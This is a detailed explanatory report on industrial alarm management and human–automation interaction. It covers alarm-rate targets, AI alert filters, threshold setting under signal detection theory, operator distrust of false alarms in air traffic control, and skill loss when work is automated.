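| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
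| Time in alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
| Stale alarms (active for about 24 hours or more) | Under 5 (ISA, IEC) or under 10 (EEMUA) | More than 20 |
| Share of all alarms from the ten most frequent | Under 1% | Over 5% |

EEMUA defines an alarm flood as beginning with a ten-minute period that has more than ten new alarms and continuing until a ten-minute period has fewer than five. Without the gap between these thresholds, which works like a deadband, one long flood could count as several short ones.

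An average alarm rate can hide floods. VanCamp shows a plant that averaged 16.5 alarms an hour, above the target of 12 but below the level at which managers would act, although its alarm rate was unacceptable for long periods. A plant can also meet the target for time in flood despite a long flood. Five hours of continuous flood, about as long as the disturbance at Milford Haven lasted, is only 0.7% of a 30-day month. Anyone approving an alarm system should therefore also look at its worst ten minutes.

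The targets come mostly from the experience of the companies on the committees. David Strobhar, a human factors engineer, told Automation World (*Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates*, 2010) that EEMUA's numbers were generally consensus estimates and that ISA's standard essentially reused them. A consortium of refiners, other operating companies and control-system vendors then paid Louisiana State University to test them.

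In the first experiment, more than 30 students handled alarms on a pipeline simulator. They responded equally fast at one, two, five and ten alarms in ten minutes, but more slowly at 20. When the display grouped alarms by priority instead of time, performance at 20 was about 40% better. The second experiment gave refinery operators and pipeline controllers 15 to 30 alarms per ten minutes for an hour. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, which Strobhar wrote with Craig Harvey of the university, reports that these professionals took about 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest. A queue built up at the highest rate because 30 alarms in ten minutes leave only 20 seconds for each. Grouping by priority helped the professionals less than the students, perhaps because the professionals faced fewer high-priority alarms.

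Strobhar and Harvey call the official targets conservative. That seems right for short bursts, although the operators in the experiment only had to handle alarms. The average target of one alarm per ten minutes is based on the time an operator needs to evaluate a problem, correct it and see the process recover, which the IChemE Safety Centre assumes is about ten minutes. A response within 26 seconds does not show that the operator has solved the problem. The rate at Milford Haven was far too high by either standard. An operator who takes 19 to 26 seconds per alarm can handle 23 to 32 alarms in ten minutes, and each operator there received 125.

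### Why alarms accumulate

On older control panels, every alarm needed its own wiring and lamp. In a digital control system, an engineer can add an alarm in a few minutes, but each one adds a little to the operator's workload. A week has 1,008 ten-minute periods, so a thousand alarms that each sound once a week would use up about the whole target of one alarm per ten minutes.

Fear of blame also discourages engineers from removing alarms. Nobody is likely to criticise an engineer for adding a useless alarm, but if an accident follows an alarm's removal, investigators will ask who removed it. Safety reviews also tend to add alarms, because a new alarm is often the cheapest way to address a newly discovered hazard. Process Engineering's *Managing alarms to eliminate overload* (2002) argues that the safety culture that followed the 1974 explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England,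 contributed to the overload at Milford Haven. This creates amplifying feedback, in which an operator misses an alarm among many others, the review after the incident asks for another alarm, and the next important one is harder to notice.

The written philosophy makes alarms harder to add and safer to remove. Anyone who proposes an alarm after an incident, including an accident investigator, must state what the operator would do in response and how long it would take. Someone who removes an alarm can point to a team's recorded decision. At existing plants, it is often unclear why an alarm was installed, so the record may have to start with what the operators remember.

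Engineers can also start with the sources that produce the most alarms. VanCamp reports that in many control systems ten sources out of thousands account for about 80% of all alarms, and fixing those ten gives operators quick relief. The IChemE Safety Centre recommends replaying the past month or year to see how many alarms the operators would have received with the proposed settings. This predicts the count well, but it cannot show how operators would have behaved with fewer alarms. Managers also need to see the list of suppressed alarms next to the count, because hiding a stale alarm lowers the count without fixing the fault.

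### AI filters

State-based suppression follows rules that engineers write by hand. An AI filter learns from past records which alarms to hide. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research on computer security, states the goal as an optimisation problem. In terms of a plant, it is to

minimise P(hidden | the alarm matters), subject to P(hidden) ≥ *τ*,

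where *τ* is the share of all alarms that the filter has to remove. A higher *τ* spares operators more work but generally makes it harder to keep every important alarm. The survey finds that models built from many simple decision trees do about as well as deep neural networks, except where the order of events or the connections between components matter. Both matter in an alarm flood, so process plants may have more to gain from neural networks.

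Some of the most striking results come from cloud computing. *AlertGuardian* (2026) describes a filter that cut the alerts from a large online gaming platform by 95%, from 300,000 a day to about 15,000. That still leaves about 100 every ten minutes, ten times the flood threshold for a control room operator, and a second AI module then decides which of them need an engineer. On critical alerts the filter had an F1 score of 0.92. F1 combines the share of critical alerts that the filter caught (recall) with the share of those it marked critical that really were (precision):

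F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A filter with an F1 score of 0.92 may miss no critical alerts, or as many as 15% of them if its precision is perfect. Whoever approves a filter for a refinery should therefore ask separately for its recall, the share of critical alerts it catches.

Suppose a filter with a recall of 92% had been working at Milford Haven, that five of the 275 alarms were essential, and that the filter hid 95% of the rest. The two operators would have seen about 18 alarms in 11 minutes, or eight each per ten minutes, which is no longer a flood. But if the filter's errors were independent, there would have been a 34% chance (1 − 0.92⁵) that it hid at least one essential alarm. Without a filter, the operators would probably have missed some essential alarms too, unless good priorities had guided them, because at the speeds in the Louisiana experiment the two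 together could have dealt with only 50 to 70 of the 275. Operators with the filter should therefore be compared with operators using a well-designed priority display, which hides nothing.

### Grouping alarms by cause

An AI can also keep all the alarms and group them by cause. When a pump stops, the operator may get separate alarms for the pump, low flow and low pressure. *Advanced Machine Learning-based Alarm Flood Monitoring Using Alarm Data* (Alinezhad, 2023) explains that faults spread through a plant along its flows of material and information. A program can therefore look for alarms that repeatedly occur together and in the same order, then show them to the operator as one group with a likely cause at the top.

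Identifying which alarm caused the others is harder than grouping related alarms. *LMT* (2026) combines the timing of alarms with what a language model can infer from their wording, and applies the method to 97 alarms from one week on a factory machine. The wording often indicated which parts were involved but rarely showed which of two related alarms had caused the other. Timing can also be misleading. If engineers put a long on-delay on the pump alarm, the low-flow alarm will sound first and look like the cause. Changing alarm settings can therefore make an unchanged grouping model wrong, so management of change has to cover both the settings and the model.

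Operators use the secondary alarms too. If the pump alarm sounds but neither flow nor pressure drops, an experienced operator will suspect the sensor. An indication that contradicted the others would have been valuable at Milford Haven, where the control system showed a closed valve as open. Stanton and colleagues argue that seemingly redundant alarms can help operators follow the state of the process and diagnose faults.

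Older experiments give some reason to doubt that removing alarms helps operators. Stanton and colleagues describe a 1989 study by Sanquist and Fujita in which a logic scheme removed 80% of alarms. Operators with the reduced display made more control actions and took longer to bring the situation under control. The display also used new colour coding, so the reduction may not have been the cause. However, a 1985 study of another logical filter also found no improvement.

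Stanton and colleagues then ran an experiment to separate the effects of the number of irrelevant alarms and the speed at which alarms arrive. Forty-five volunteers picked out target messages that made up 2%, 6% or 10% of a scrolling list. They did worse when a message arrived every second than when one arrived every four or eight seconds, but the share of targets made no detectable difference. With only five people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The results suggest that a filter helps mainly by slowing the rate at which alarms arrive, which engineers can also do by removing alarms that were never needed. None of these experiments tested a modern AI filter, and AlertGuardian's 95% refers to the number of alerts, not to how well people responded to those that remained.

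Other tools try to give the operator more time before the alarm. Honeywell (2025) reports that its AI forecast five events at TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, on average 12 minutes before the alarm. Operators there had lacked time to choose which non-critical equipment to switch off when problems arose, according to Control Global's *Honeywell’s predictive AI proves itself at TotalEnergies*, so 12 minutes could be very useful. Five events are too few to show how often the tool would miss one. Each forecast also gives the operator another message, so it should pass the same test of having a defined response and enough time to carry it out.

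A plant that installs a filter can reduce the risk by exempting its most important alarms and keeping the complete list one click away. The filter may still weaken the careful selection of alarms that made it workable. Once operators no longer see low-value alarms, they stop complaining about them, and engineers have less reason to remove old ones or refuse new ones. The number of hidden alarms can then grow for years until the filter fails and they all return to the screen, probably during a disturbance. Engineers should therefore apply the alarm rate targets to both the unfiltered alarms and those the operator sees.

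## Setting alert thresholds when operators adapt to false alarms

After choosing which alarms a control room needs, a team has to decide how much evidence of a problem should trigger each one. This also applies to an AI model, which typically computes a score and gives an alert when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more problems but also causes more false alarms, which can weaken operators' responses to alarms enough to cancel some or all of the gain.

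### Sensitivity and threshold

Engineers analyse the choice of threshold with signal detection theory, which classifies each interval of time by whether there is a real problem and whether the system gives an alert. During a real problem, an alert is a hit and silence is a miss. When there is no problem, an alert is a false alarm and silence is a correct rejection. The hit rate *H* is the share of real problems that set off an alert, and the false alarm rate *F* is the share of problem-free intervals in which an alert sounds.

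A useful system gives higher scores, on average, when there is a real problem, but the two sets of scores overlap. Sensitivity, written *d'*, measures how far apart they are:

*d'* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Moving the threshold changes *H* and *F* together but not *d'*. To catch more problems without more false alarms, engineers have to raise *d'*, usually by giving the system better information.

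Conflict Alert warns US air traffic controllers that two aircraft are about to come too close. The software projects each aircraft's path forward over a fixed look-ahead time and gives an alert if the projected distance falls below the required separation (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, report for the FAA, 2007). Suppose two aircraft are heading for the same point, and one of them is due to turn away in 12 seconds. Software that does not have the flight plan will give a false alarm. A shorter look-ahead time would prevent it, but would also make some true alerts come too late, because the controller has to notice the alert, read the altitudes, choose an instruction and radio it to a pilot, who then has to turn the aircraft. If the projection included the planned turn, the software could avoid the false alarm without reducing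 the warning time.

### Why most alerts about rare problems are false

An operator who hears an alert wants to know how likely it is to be real. This is its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that point to a real problem. If a real problem occurs in a share *p* of intervals, then true alerts occur in *H* × *p* of all intervals and false ones in *F* × (1 − *p*). Bayes' rule gives

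PPV = *H* × *p* ÷ [*H* × *p* + *F* × (1 − *p*)]

Suppose a real problem occurs in one interval out of 1,000, and engineers can choose between two settings. The table shows the expected results for each over 100,000 intervals, 100 of which contain a real problem.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 95% | 80% |
| False alarm rate | 2% | 0.2% |
| Sensitivity (*d'*) | 3.70 | 3.72 |
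| Hits | 95 | 80 |
| False alarms | 1,998 | 200 |
| Positive predictive value | 4.5% | 28.6% |

The sensitivities are almost equal, so A and B are in effect the same detector with different thresholds. A's false alarm rate is only 2%, but problem-free intervals are so common that 21 of every 22 of its alerts are false. Some people use "false alarm rate" to mean the share of alerts that are false, which for A is over 95%, so readers of a supplier's brochure may need to ask which meaning it uses.

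A catches more problems than B on its own, but an alert is useful only if someone acts on it. Let *r*_A and *r*_B be the shares of true alerts that operators act on. A leads to more detections overall only if

0.95 × *r*_A > 0.80 × *r*_B, or *r*_A ÷ *r*_B > 0.80 ÷ 0.95 = 0.84

If operators act on 90% of B's true alerts, they must act on more than 76% of A's. Operators also notice some problems without any alert, but this does not change the ratio as long as they are as likely to notice a problem after dismissing an alert as when there was no alert.

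### Why designers favour sensitive thresholds

Changing from B to A catches 15 more problems and adds about 1,800 false alarms, or 120 for each extra problem caught. If operators responded equally well to both settings, A would be the better choice whenever a miss does more than 120 times as much harm as a false alarm, as a missed mid-air collision easily does. Allendoerfer and colleagues give this difference in harm as the reason air traffic alerts have low thresholds.

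Misses also take up attention, because operators who expect them have to keep watching the instruments. In *Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2014), 65 students watched engine gauges while doing two other tasks. Some had no aid, and the rest had an alarm that caught between 69% and 94% of faults and was designed to give no false alarms. Every group with an alarm did better at catching faults than the group without one. With the least reliable alarm, however, the students had to put more attention into watching the gauges, and their relative performance on one of the other tasks declined. Setting B, which catches 80% of faults, is near the middle of the range tested.

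Some of the best experimental support for sensitive thresholds comes from Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*. Student pilots did a steering task while watching a traffic display for conflicts. The alert made 10 misses and 10 false alarms in 80 events with a neutral threshold, and 4 misses and 16 false alarms with a more sensitive one. The pilots complied less with the sensitive alert but judged conflicts more accurately and steered better, possibly because they had less need to check the traffic display when the alert was silent.

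These results may not carry over to rare problems. More than half of the events in the pilots' experiment were real conflicts, so the sensitive threshold lowered the positive predictive value only from 78% to 72%. Changing from B to A lowers it from 28.6% to 4.5%. Operators would also soon learn how often A is wrong, because it gives a false alarm about once every 50 intervals. B misses a problem only about once every 5,000 intervals, so they might work with it for a long time before they noticed a miss.

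### Compliance, reliance and whether they are independent

Joachim Meyer introduced the distinction between compliance (acting when an alert sounds) and reliance (assuming all is well while it is silent). For an ideal operator, the two would be independent. Compliance would depend on the positive predictive value, and reliance on the negative predictive value, the share of silent intervals with no problem. Frequent false alarms would therefore make an ideal operator doubt the next alert without making them doubt the silence.

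*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students who tracked a moving target with a joystick while monitoring a gauge. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. A third group's aid caught all 40 faults but also gave 32 false alarms, and the last group's aid gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 faults. Misses reduced only students' reliance on the aid's silence. When the miss-prone aid gave an alert, students responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as with the perfect aid. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds to respond to true alerts. They also tracked the target worse even before any alert had sounded, which suggests that they were checking the gauge when they could have relied on the silence.

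The students may also have checked the gauge early because they expected an alert. The false-alarm-prone aid gave one in 72 of 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start. Dixon and colleagues mention this kind of preview as one possible explanation. Another is that false alarms are more noticeable than misses and so do more damage to trust in general.

Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, made false alarms and misses equally noticeable. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, with a red or green cue before each image and feedback after each answer. When the researchers lowered the share of correct green cues from 95% to 75%, compliance with the red cues did not detectably change. When they lowered the share of correct red cues by the same amount, the students stopped relying on the green ones. False alarms therefore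 seem to damage reliance even when misses are just as visible, but the groups were small, and the researchers could have failed to detect a modest effect of misses on compliance.

This weakens one argument for sensitive thresholds, which is that they let operators relax while the alert is silent. Wickens and Colcombe's pilots seemed to benefit in this way when 28% of their alerts were false. Dixon and colleagues' students did not benefit when 44% were false, and Wiczorek and colleagues' students did not benefit even when only 25% were. The tasks differed too much for these results to give a safe limit on the share of false alerts. Designers should therefore measure how often operators check the instruments while the alert is silent, as well as how they respond to alerts.

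### Distrust, fatigue and overload

Operators may fail to respond to an alert for at least three reasons, which need different remedies.

Learned distrust, or the "cry wolf" effect, comes from experience of false alarms. Schuler and Yang, in *Human operators' blind compliance, reliance, and dependence behaviors*, combined 68 data points from eight publications in which people did two tasks at once. The share of alerts that people followed without checking rose by about 0.82 points for each percentage point of positive predictive value. A's positive predictive value is 24 points lower than B's, so the share of its alerts followed without checking would be about 20 points lower. That loss would be too large, because if operators acted on every true alert from B, A would lose its advantage once they ignored more than 16% of its own.

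However, checking the instruments before acting does not count as compliance in that analysis, and control room operators can usually check. Whether they have time for about 2,100 checks instead of 280 may matter more.

Averages also hide large differences between people. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang gave 41 students 100 trials with an aid whose alerts were right 70% of the time. On average, the students followed 29% of alerts without checking them in the first quarter of the trials and 54% in the last. But by the end, 31 of the 41 were following either more than 90% or less than 10% of the alerts, with almost equal numbers in each group. If operators behave in the same way, the chance that someone acts on an alert depends heavily on who is on shift, and the average response rate could meet the 84% condition even if some operators ignored nearly every alert.

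Alert fatigue is a weaker or slower response after exposure to many alerts. It can occur even when the alerts are true, for example if they repeat what the operator already knows. Allendoerfer and colleagues cite one study in which anaesthetists responded to only 3.4% of operating-room alarms, and another in which up to 75% of alarms were false or a nuisance. If about a quarter of the alarms were valid, distrust alone would hardly explain such a low response rate. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different studies, and a valid alarm does not always call for action. Making alerts louder is a poor remedy because people may muffle them. In the 1990s, accident investigators found that someone at an air traffic facility had covered the speaker for low-altitude warnings with paper and masking tape to muffle it.

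Overload can make operators miss alarms even when they trust them. The operators at Milford Haven would not have had time to read all the alarms even if they had trusted every one. Fewer alerts would help with all three problems, while better prioritisation would mainly reduce overload and a higher predictive value would mainly reduce distrust.

Engineers can use the alarm log to look for the cause of slow or missed responses. If responses are slow only in busy periods, overload is likely. If operators neglect one type of alert even on quiet shifts, and that type is usually false, they have probably learned to distrust it. Slow responses to all types, including reliable ones, suggest fatigue. The alert settings affect overload, distrust and fatigue. If intervals are one minute long and a control room has ten such alerts, setting A would produce about two alerts every ten minutes, double the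 usual target for the average alarm rate, while setting B would produce about 0.3.

### Is there a minimum accuracy?

The FAA wanted to know how accurate an aid must be before it does more good than harm. It was considering whether to put Conflict Probe, which looks up to 20 minutes ahead, on the main radar display, and controllers generally thought that it gave too many false or needless alerts. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, combined 34 comparisons from 12 studies of people working with and without an imperfect aid. They measured accuracy as the share of all events, with or without a real problem, that the aid judged correctly. They measured the benefit as the difference in performance divided by its standard deviation. The best-fitting line was

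benefit = 7.11 × accuracy − 4.64

Across the 12 studies, aids helped on average when their accuracy was above 65% and did harm when it was below. But the 95% interval for this break-even point runs from 39% to 72%, and accuracy explained only about a quarter of the variation in benefit. Only two studies found that an aid made people perform worse. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks, and without them there would be no break-even point to estimate. One of the 12 studies tested certified air traffic controllers.

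Overall accuracy is also misleading when problems are rare. Setting A is 98.0% accurate and B is 99.8%, so both pass easily, but a broken system that never gives an alert would be 99.9% accurate. Rein and colleagues had the same difficulty with Conflict Probe, which passed when they counted a large set of correct rejections and failed when they counted none. An engineer who cites the 65% figure should therefore say which events are in the calculation.

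The analysis found no reliable link between positive predictive value and benefit. This does not necessarily contradict the evidence on distrust, because the 12 studies involved very different tasks. In one of them, students searching a display did much better with an aid even though only 23% of its alerts were real. They had no other task to interrupt, and the alerts narrowed down where to look. A low predictive value probably does more harm when each alert takes the operator away from other work.

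### Conflict alerts in real air traffic

In a study of five air traffic control facilities, controllers at those with more false conflict alerts did not respond to true alerts less often or more slowly, although laboratory results, applied directly, would predict that they did. Aircraft at these facilities did not lose separation more often either. The study, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), used radar tracks from around 497 conflict alerts to check whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed course and how long that took. Overall, 47% of the alerts were false.

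One likely reason is that controllers often act before the alert sounds, as Wickens and colleagues found. In the FAA report, which covers 607 conflict alerts and 178 low-altitude warnings from 22 facilities, when controllers acted, they did so before the alert in about two-thirds of cases. Distrust of an alert cannot delay a controller who has already acted. These responses therefore partly measure how well controllers watch the traffic. Compliance matters most in the rare cases where a controller has overlooked a conflict, and an overall response rate can hide how controllers respond in those cases.

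The alerts were also easier to judge than those in many experiments. A controller can often see from the radar display why an alert sounded, for example because the software did not know about a planned turn. Dixon and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately made their gauge hard to read, so checking it took effort. In the field study, 47% of alerts were false, so the predictive value was 53%, about twelve times that of setting A. The study is therefore no evidence that controllers would tolerate alerts that are almost always false.

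The study could also have missed a moderate effect. Its 497 alerts included about 263 true ones, an average of 53 per facility. A simple comparison of two facilities would need more than 100 true alerts from each to have a good chance of detecting a fall in response rate from 90% to 76%, which would be enough to cancel A's advantage over B. Differences in traffic and staff between facilities could also mask an effect of false alerts. The study is good evidence against a large cry wolf effect under those conditions, but much weaker evidence against a small one.

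An alert can be true but redundant because the controller already knows about the problem. In the FAA report, controllers made no response to 62% of conflict alerts at en route centres and 44% at terminal facilities, which handle traffic near airports. None of these cases led to an operational error, the FAA's term for a controller's failure to keep aircraft far enough apart. When Allendoerfer and colleagues also counted alerts that came after the controller had acted, they estimated that 81–87% of conflict alerts were unnecessary. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2008) gives only the 62% and 44% figures. Whoever sets a threshold has to decide whether to count true but redundant alerts, since they interrupt the operator even though they do not make the system less accurate.

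False alerts can be far more common than in these studies. Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), in *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, examined 315 conflict alerts from 11 months in West African upper airspace and found that only two were real. Most of the false alerts occurred because the software, which combined radar data with the positions that aircraft broadcast, sometimes registered one aircraft as two. The researchers attribute another 55 to the controllers, who closed an aircraft's flight record shortly before it left their airspace, probably to reduce their workload.

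Of the 26 controllers surveyed, seven said they inhibited these alerts because they came so often, and the other 19 said they examined each one before acknowledging it. There was only about one alert a day, so the seven were probably not overloaded and more likely distrusted the alerts. Diack and colleagues report no incidents and suggest that other, more accurate warnings may have compensated. But two real conflicts in 11 months are too few to show that ignoring the alert is safe.

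### Graded alerts

A graded alert has more than one threshold, so operators can respond strongly to the most likely problems while still receiving weaker warnings. Allendoerfer and colleagues recommend alerts that become more conspicuous as a situation becomes more urgent, and a snooze function that would bring back a suppressed alert if the situation met further criteria.

Experiments on graded alerts have produced mixed results. Wickens and Colcombe cite a 1988 study in which graded alerts improved responses when a second task was difficult, but the pilots they tested themselves did no better with three levels than with two. In their first experiment, the graded alert sped up responses when steering was easy but slowed them when it was hard. Their three-level system was also slightly less sensitive than the two-level one (a *d'* of 1.15 against 1.33), so the comparison was not entirely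 fair.

Settings A and B could work together as a graded alert, with a strong alert for anything that passes B's threshold and a weak one for anything that passes only A's. Over 100,000 intervals, operators would receive 280 strong alerts, of which 28.6% would be real, and about 1,800 weak ones, of which 15, or 0.8%, would be real. In Wickens and Colcombe's experiments, half of the middle-level alerts were real. Operators would probably soon learn to ignore the weak alerts, since more than 99% would be false. If the weak alerts made a sound, operators might begin to ignore the strong ones too.

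The weak level could instead be a silent mark on the display that operators check when they have time. This would keep some of A's extra detections without the interruptions. Engineers would still need to check how often operators look at the marks, and whether they start to assume that a problem without a strong alert is harmless. Results from a short trial might be too optimistic, because operators can keep adapting for months.

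## Deciding how much of the work to automate

An alert only signals that something needs attention. Operators still have to work out what is wrong, choose a response and carry it out, and designers can automate any of these steps too. Results usually improve while the automation works, but operators get less practice and may cope worse when it fails.

### Four stages of the work

A common starting point is *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which divides the work into gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A machine can do a little or a lot at each stage. The table gives examples for a leak of cooling water in a nuclear plant.

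| Stage | Lower degree of automation | Higher degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Puts all relevant readings on one screen | Chooses which readings to show and hides the rest |
| Analysing it | Calculates how fast water is escaping | Names the leaking pipe |
| Deciding | Lists several possible responses | Selects one, which goes ahead unless the operator vetoes it |
| Acting | Closes the valves in order once the operator starts the sequence | Closes the valves by itself and reports afterwards |

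The degree of automation rises when the machine does more within a stage or also takes on a later stage. This gives only a partial ranking. If one machine identifies the leaking pipe but suggests no responses, and another does little analysis but lists possible responses, neither is clearly more automated than the other.

Some engineers have found such rankings of little use. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning cite several airlines that set rigid levels of automation for their pilots and later dropped the levels, because pilots switch on the autopilot's features separately and in many combinations. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, they report trying to calculate the degree of automation in six simulated nuclear scenarios from records of what the automatic devices did. They could reach almost any classification, depending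 on the formula. Writing down who does what at each stage is therefore safer than giving a whole system a single level.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating a process can make the operator's job harder. In her account, a designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible. The operators are left with whatever tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, however badly those tasks fit together. They must also watch the automation and take over when it fails.

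Taking over from automation requires skill. When experienced operators move a process to a new level, they make few adjustments and it settles quickly, while beginners overshoot and have to correct. People lose this sense of when and how much to adjust if they do not use it, so after years of watching, an expert may control the process like a beginner. If the readings then swing, the operator cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last adjustment was too large.

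Diagnosis suffers in a similar way. People recall knowledge more easily if they use it often. They learn to diagnose problems by acting and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Operators who take over suddenly also lack a picture of what the process has been doing. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build that picture.

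Monitoring an automated plant is also hard, because even highly motivated people cannot keep looking for rare events for more than about half an hour. The plant therefore needs alarms, and someone has to notice when the alarms fail, which nobody at FirstEnergy did in 2003. Companies also automate decisions because a computer can make them faster and use more data than a person can. An operator therefore cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

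Operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong. This takes more skill than normal running, but operators lose skill when automation leaves them little practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may require the most spending on training. She drew on studies that support individual steps of her argument, such as the limits of attention, but did not measure how fast skill fades.

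Automation can create an amplifying feedback loop. Suppose a plant has 12 small leaks a year and six crews, so each crew diagnoses two. If an AI takes over and diagnoses 95% of them correctly, the crews are left with 0.6 leaks a year, or one per crew every ten years. These will mostly be leaks with unusual symptoms, and the crews will probably handle them badly. A manager who compares the crews' record with the AI's will see good reason to automate more, even though the crews' record is poor partly because the AI has left them with less practice and harder cases.

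Operators sometimes resist automation. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual. Running the process manually presumably helped the operators keep their skills, though it may have affected the product.

### Experiments on the trade-off

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, compare highly automated systems to tall trees, which fall harder. They tested this "lumberjack effect" in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared degrees of automation. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each one by degree of automation and by result, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of +1 means the result always rose with more automation, and −1 means it always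 fell.

The amount of automation had an average correlation of +0.51 with routine performance and −0.24 with workload, so more automation tended to help while it worked. The average correlation was −0.29 with situation awareness (the operator's knowledge of the process's current state and where it is heading) and −0.34 with performance after the automation broke down. These correlations measure how consistent the effects were, not how large. Only nine of the experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and five of those found a decline.

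The trade-off looked steeper when the machine went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that made this comparison, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. One explanation is that people who choose their own actions have to keep track of the process. But only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, so this is weak evidence that people should always choose the action.

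Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015), in *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, found the same trade-off in a simplified simulation of a process plant. They also tested a popular compromise in which the operator decides which of four tasks to automate. In normal operation, this worked better than a fixed intermediate level, where the machine proposed actions and the operator picked one, but it did not improve situation awareness or fault handling.

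### Whether professional crews show it too

Jamieson and Skraaning object that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and that one of these gave military personnel tasks outside their expertise. In an experiment with air traffic controllers, the degree of automation did not significantly affect any of the measures in the meta-analysis. In another experiment, airline pilots did better at routine work with more automation, but the experiment provided no figure for performance after a breakdown.

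Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, reported a test with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a nuclear plant's whole control room. Eight crews followed procedures by hand and with three versions of a computerised procedure aid. In every scenario a relief valve stuck open, and the crew had to close another valve to stop the loss of coolant. The crews had better situation awareness with more automation, and the researchers found no effect on workload or on how well the crews handled the failure. The experiment was run in 2002, so the aid had little in common with today's AI.

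Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test because the aid was still working when the valve failed, and a working aid might well help a crew through a fault. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether gains in routine performance came with losses during failures. On the awareness questionnaire, operators judged how important various readings had been, which they could do without knowing whether a particular valve was open. In their own ratings, operators felt more out of the loop with more automation, which fits the lumberjack effect.

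Wickens and colleagues also doubted that eight crews were enough. In a simple comparison of two conditions, eight crews give an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is large, averaging about 1.2 times its standard deviation across crews. The experimenters later added two more scenarios from the same series, which they calculated raised the chance of detecting an effect to 94%, but they still found no effect on response time or performance. They also argued that operators may have rated the aid poorly because it was unfamiliar.

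Two other simulator studies in Jamieson and Skraaning's slides support the same conclusion. In one, automated procedures made routine work more efficient without detectably worsening performance when something failed. However, the participants were mostly engineers working alone, and the reported statistics suggest there were only about six. In the other, automation took a nuclear plant from a cold start to 50% power while experts looked for moments when the crew had lost track of what was happening. The experts identified 17 probable cases, but Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance did not occur.

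These results are a good reason not to apply figures from student experiments directly to a control room. But they do not show that professional crews are unaffected by the trade-off, because the main experiment tested only one kind of failure.

### What counts as an automation failure

The same two researchers took up that problem in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), which argues that some definitions of automation failure are too narrow and others too broad. Most laboratory experiments use an aid that stops working or gives a wrong answer for no apparent reason. In real accidents, automation often does what its designers intended, but in the wrong circumstances. Before a Turkish Airlines flight crashed near Amsterdam in 2009, a faulty altimeter led the automatic throttle to reduce power as if the aircraft were about to touch down.

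Fifteen commentaries followed, and none defended the usual laboratory failures as realistic. One critic, who otherwise largely agreed with Wickens and colleagues, accepted the stuck valve as a fair test because many real failures are like it. Others wanted a definition that also covered poor training or bad organisation. The experimenters resisted because a term that covers every bad outcome is hard to test.

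What a test of a leak-diagnosis aid must include depends on how failure is defined. The aid might go blank, in which case the crew knows it must diagnose the leak without it. It might identify the correct pipe and order a valve to close, but the valve sticks. Or it might name the wrong pipe because a humidity sensor has drifted, with nothing on the screen to suggest an error. The failure in the nuclear experiment resembled the stuck valve, so the experiment is weak evidence about how a crew would cope with a wrong diagnosis that shows no sign of error.

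### Recent evidence on skill loss

Some of the most direct evidence on AI and skill loss comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the software, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The fall was 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

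The fall may have other causes. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the patients examined before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and that the number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* reports a prospective trial of 5,013 examinations by 13 doctors, which found no significant change in unaided detection after they had used AI. Inexperienced doctors found more polyps while the AI was on, but afterwards they kept only part of that gain, if any.

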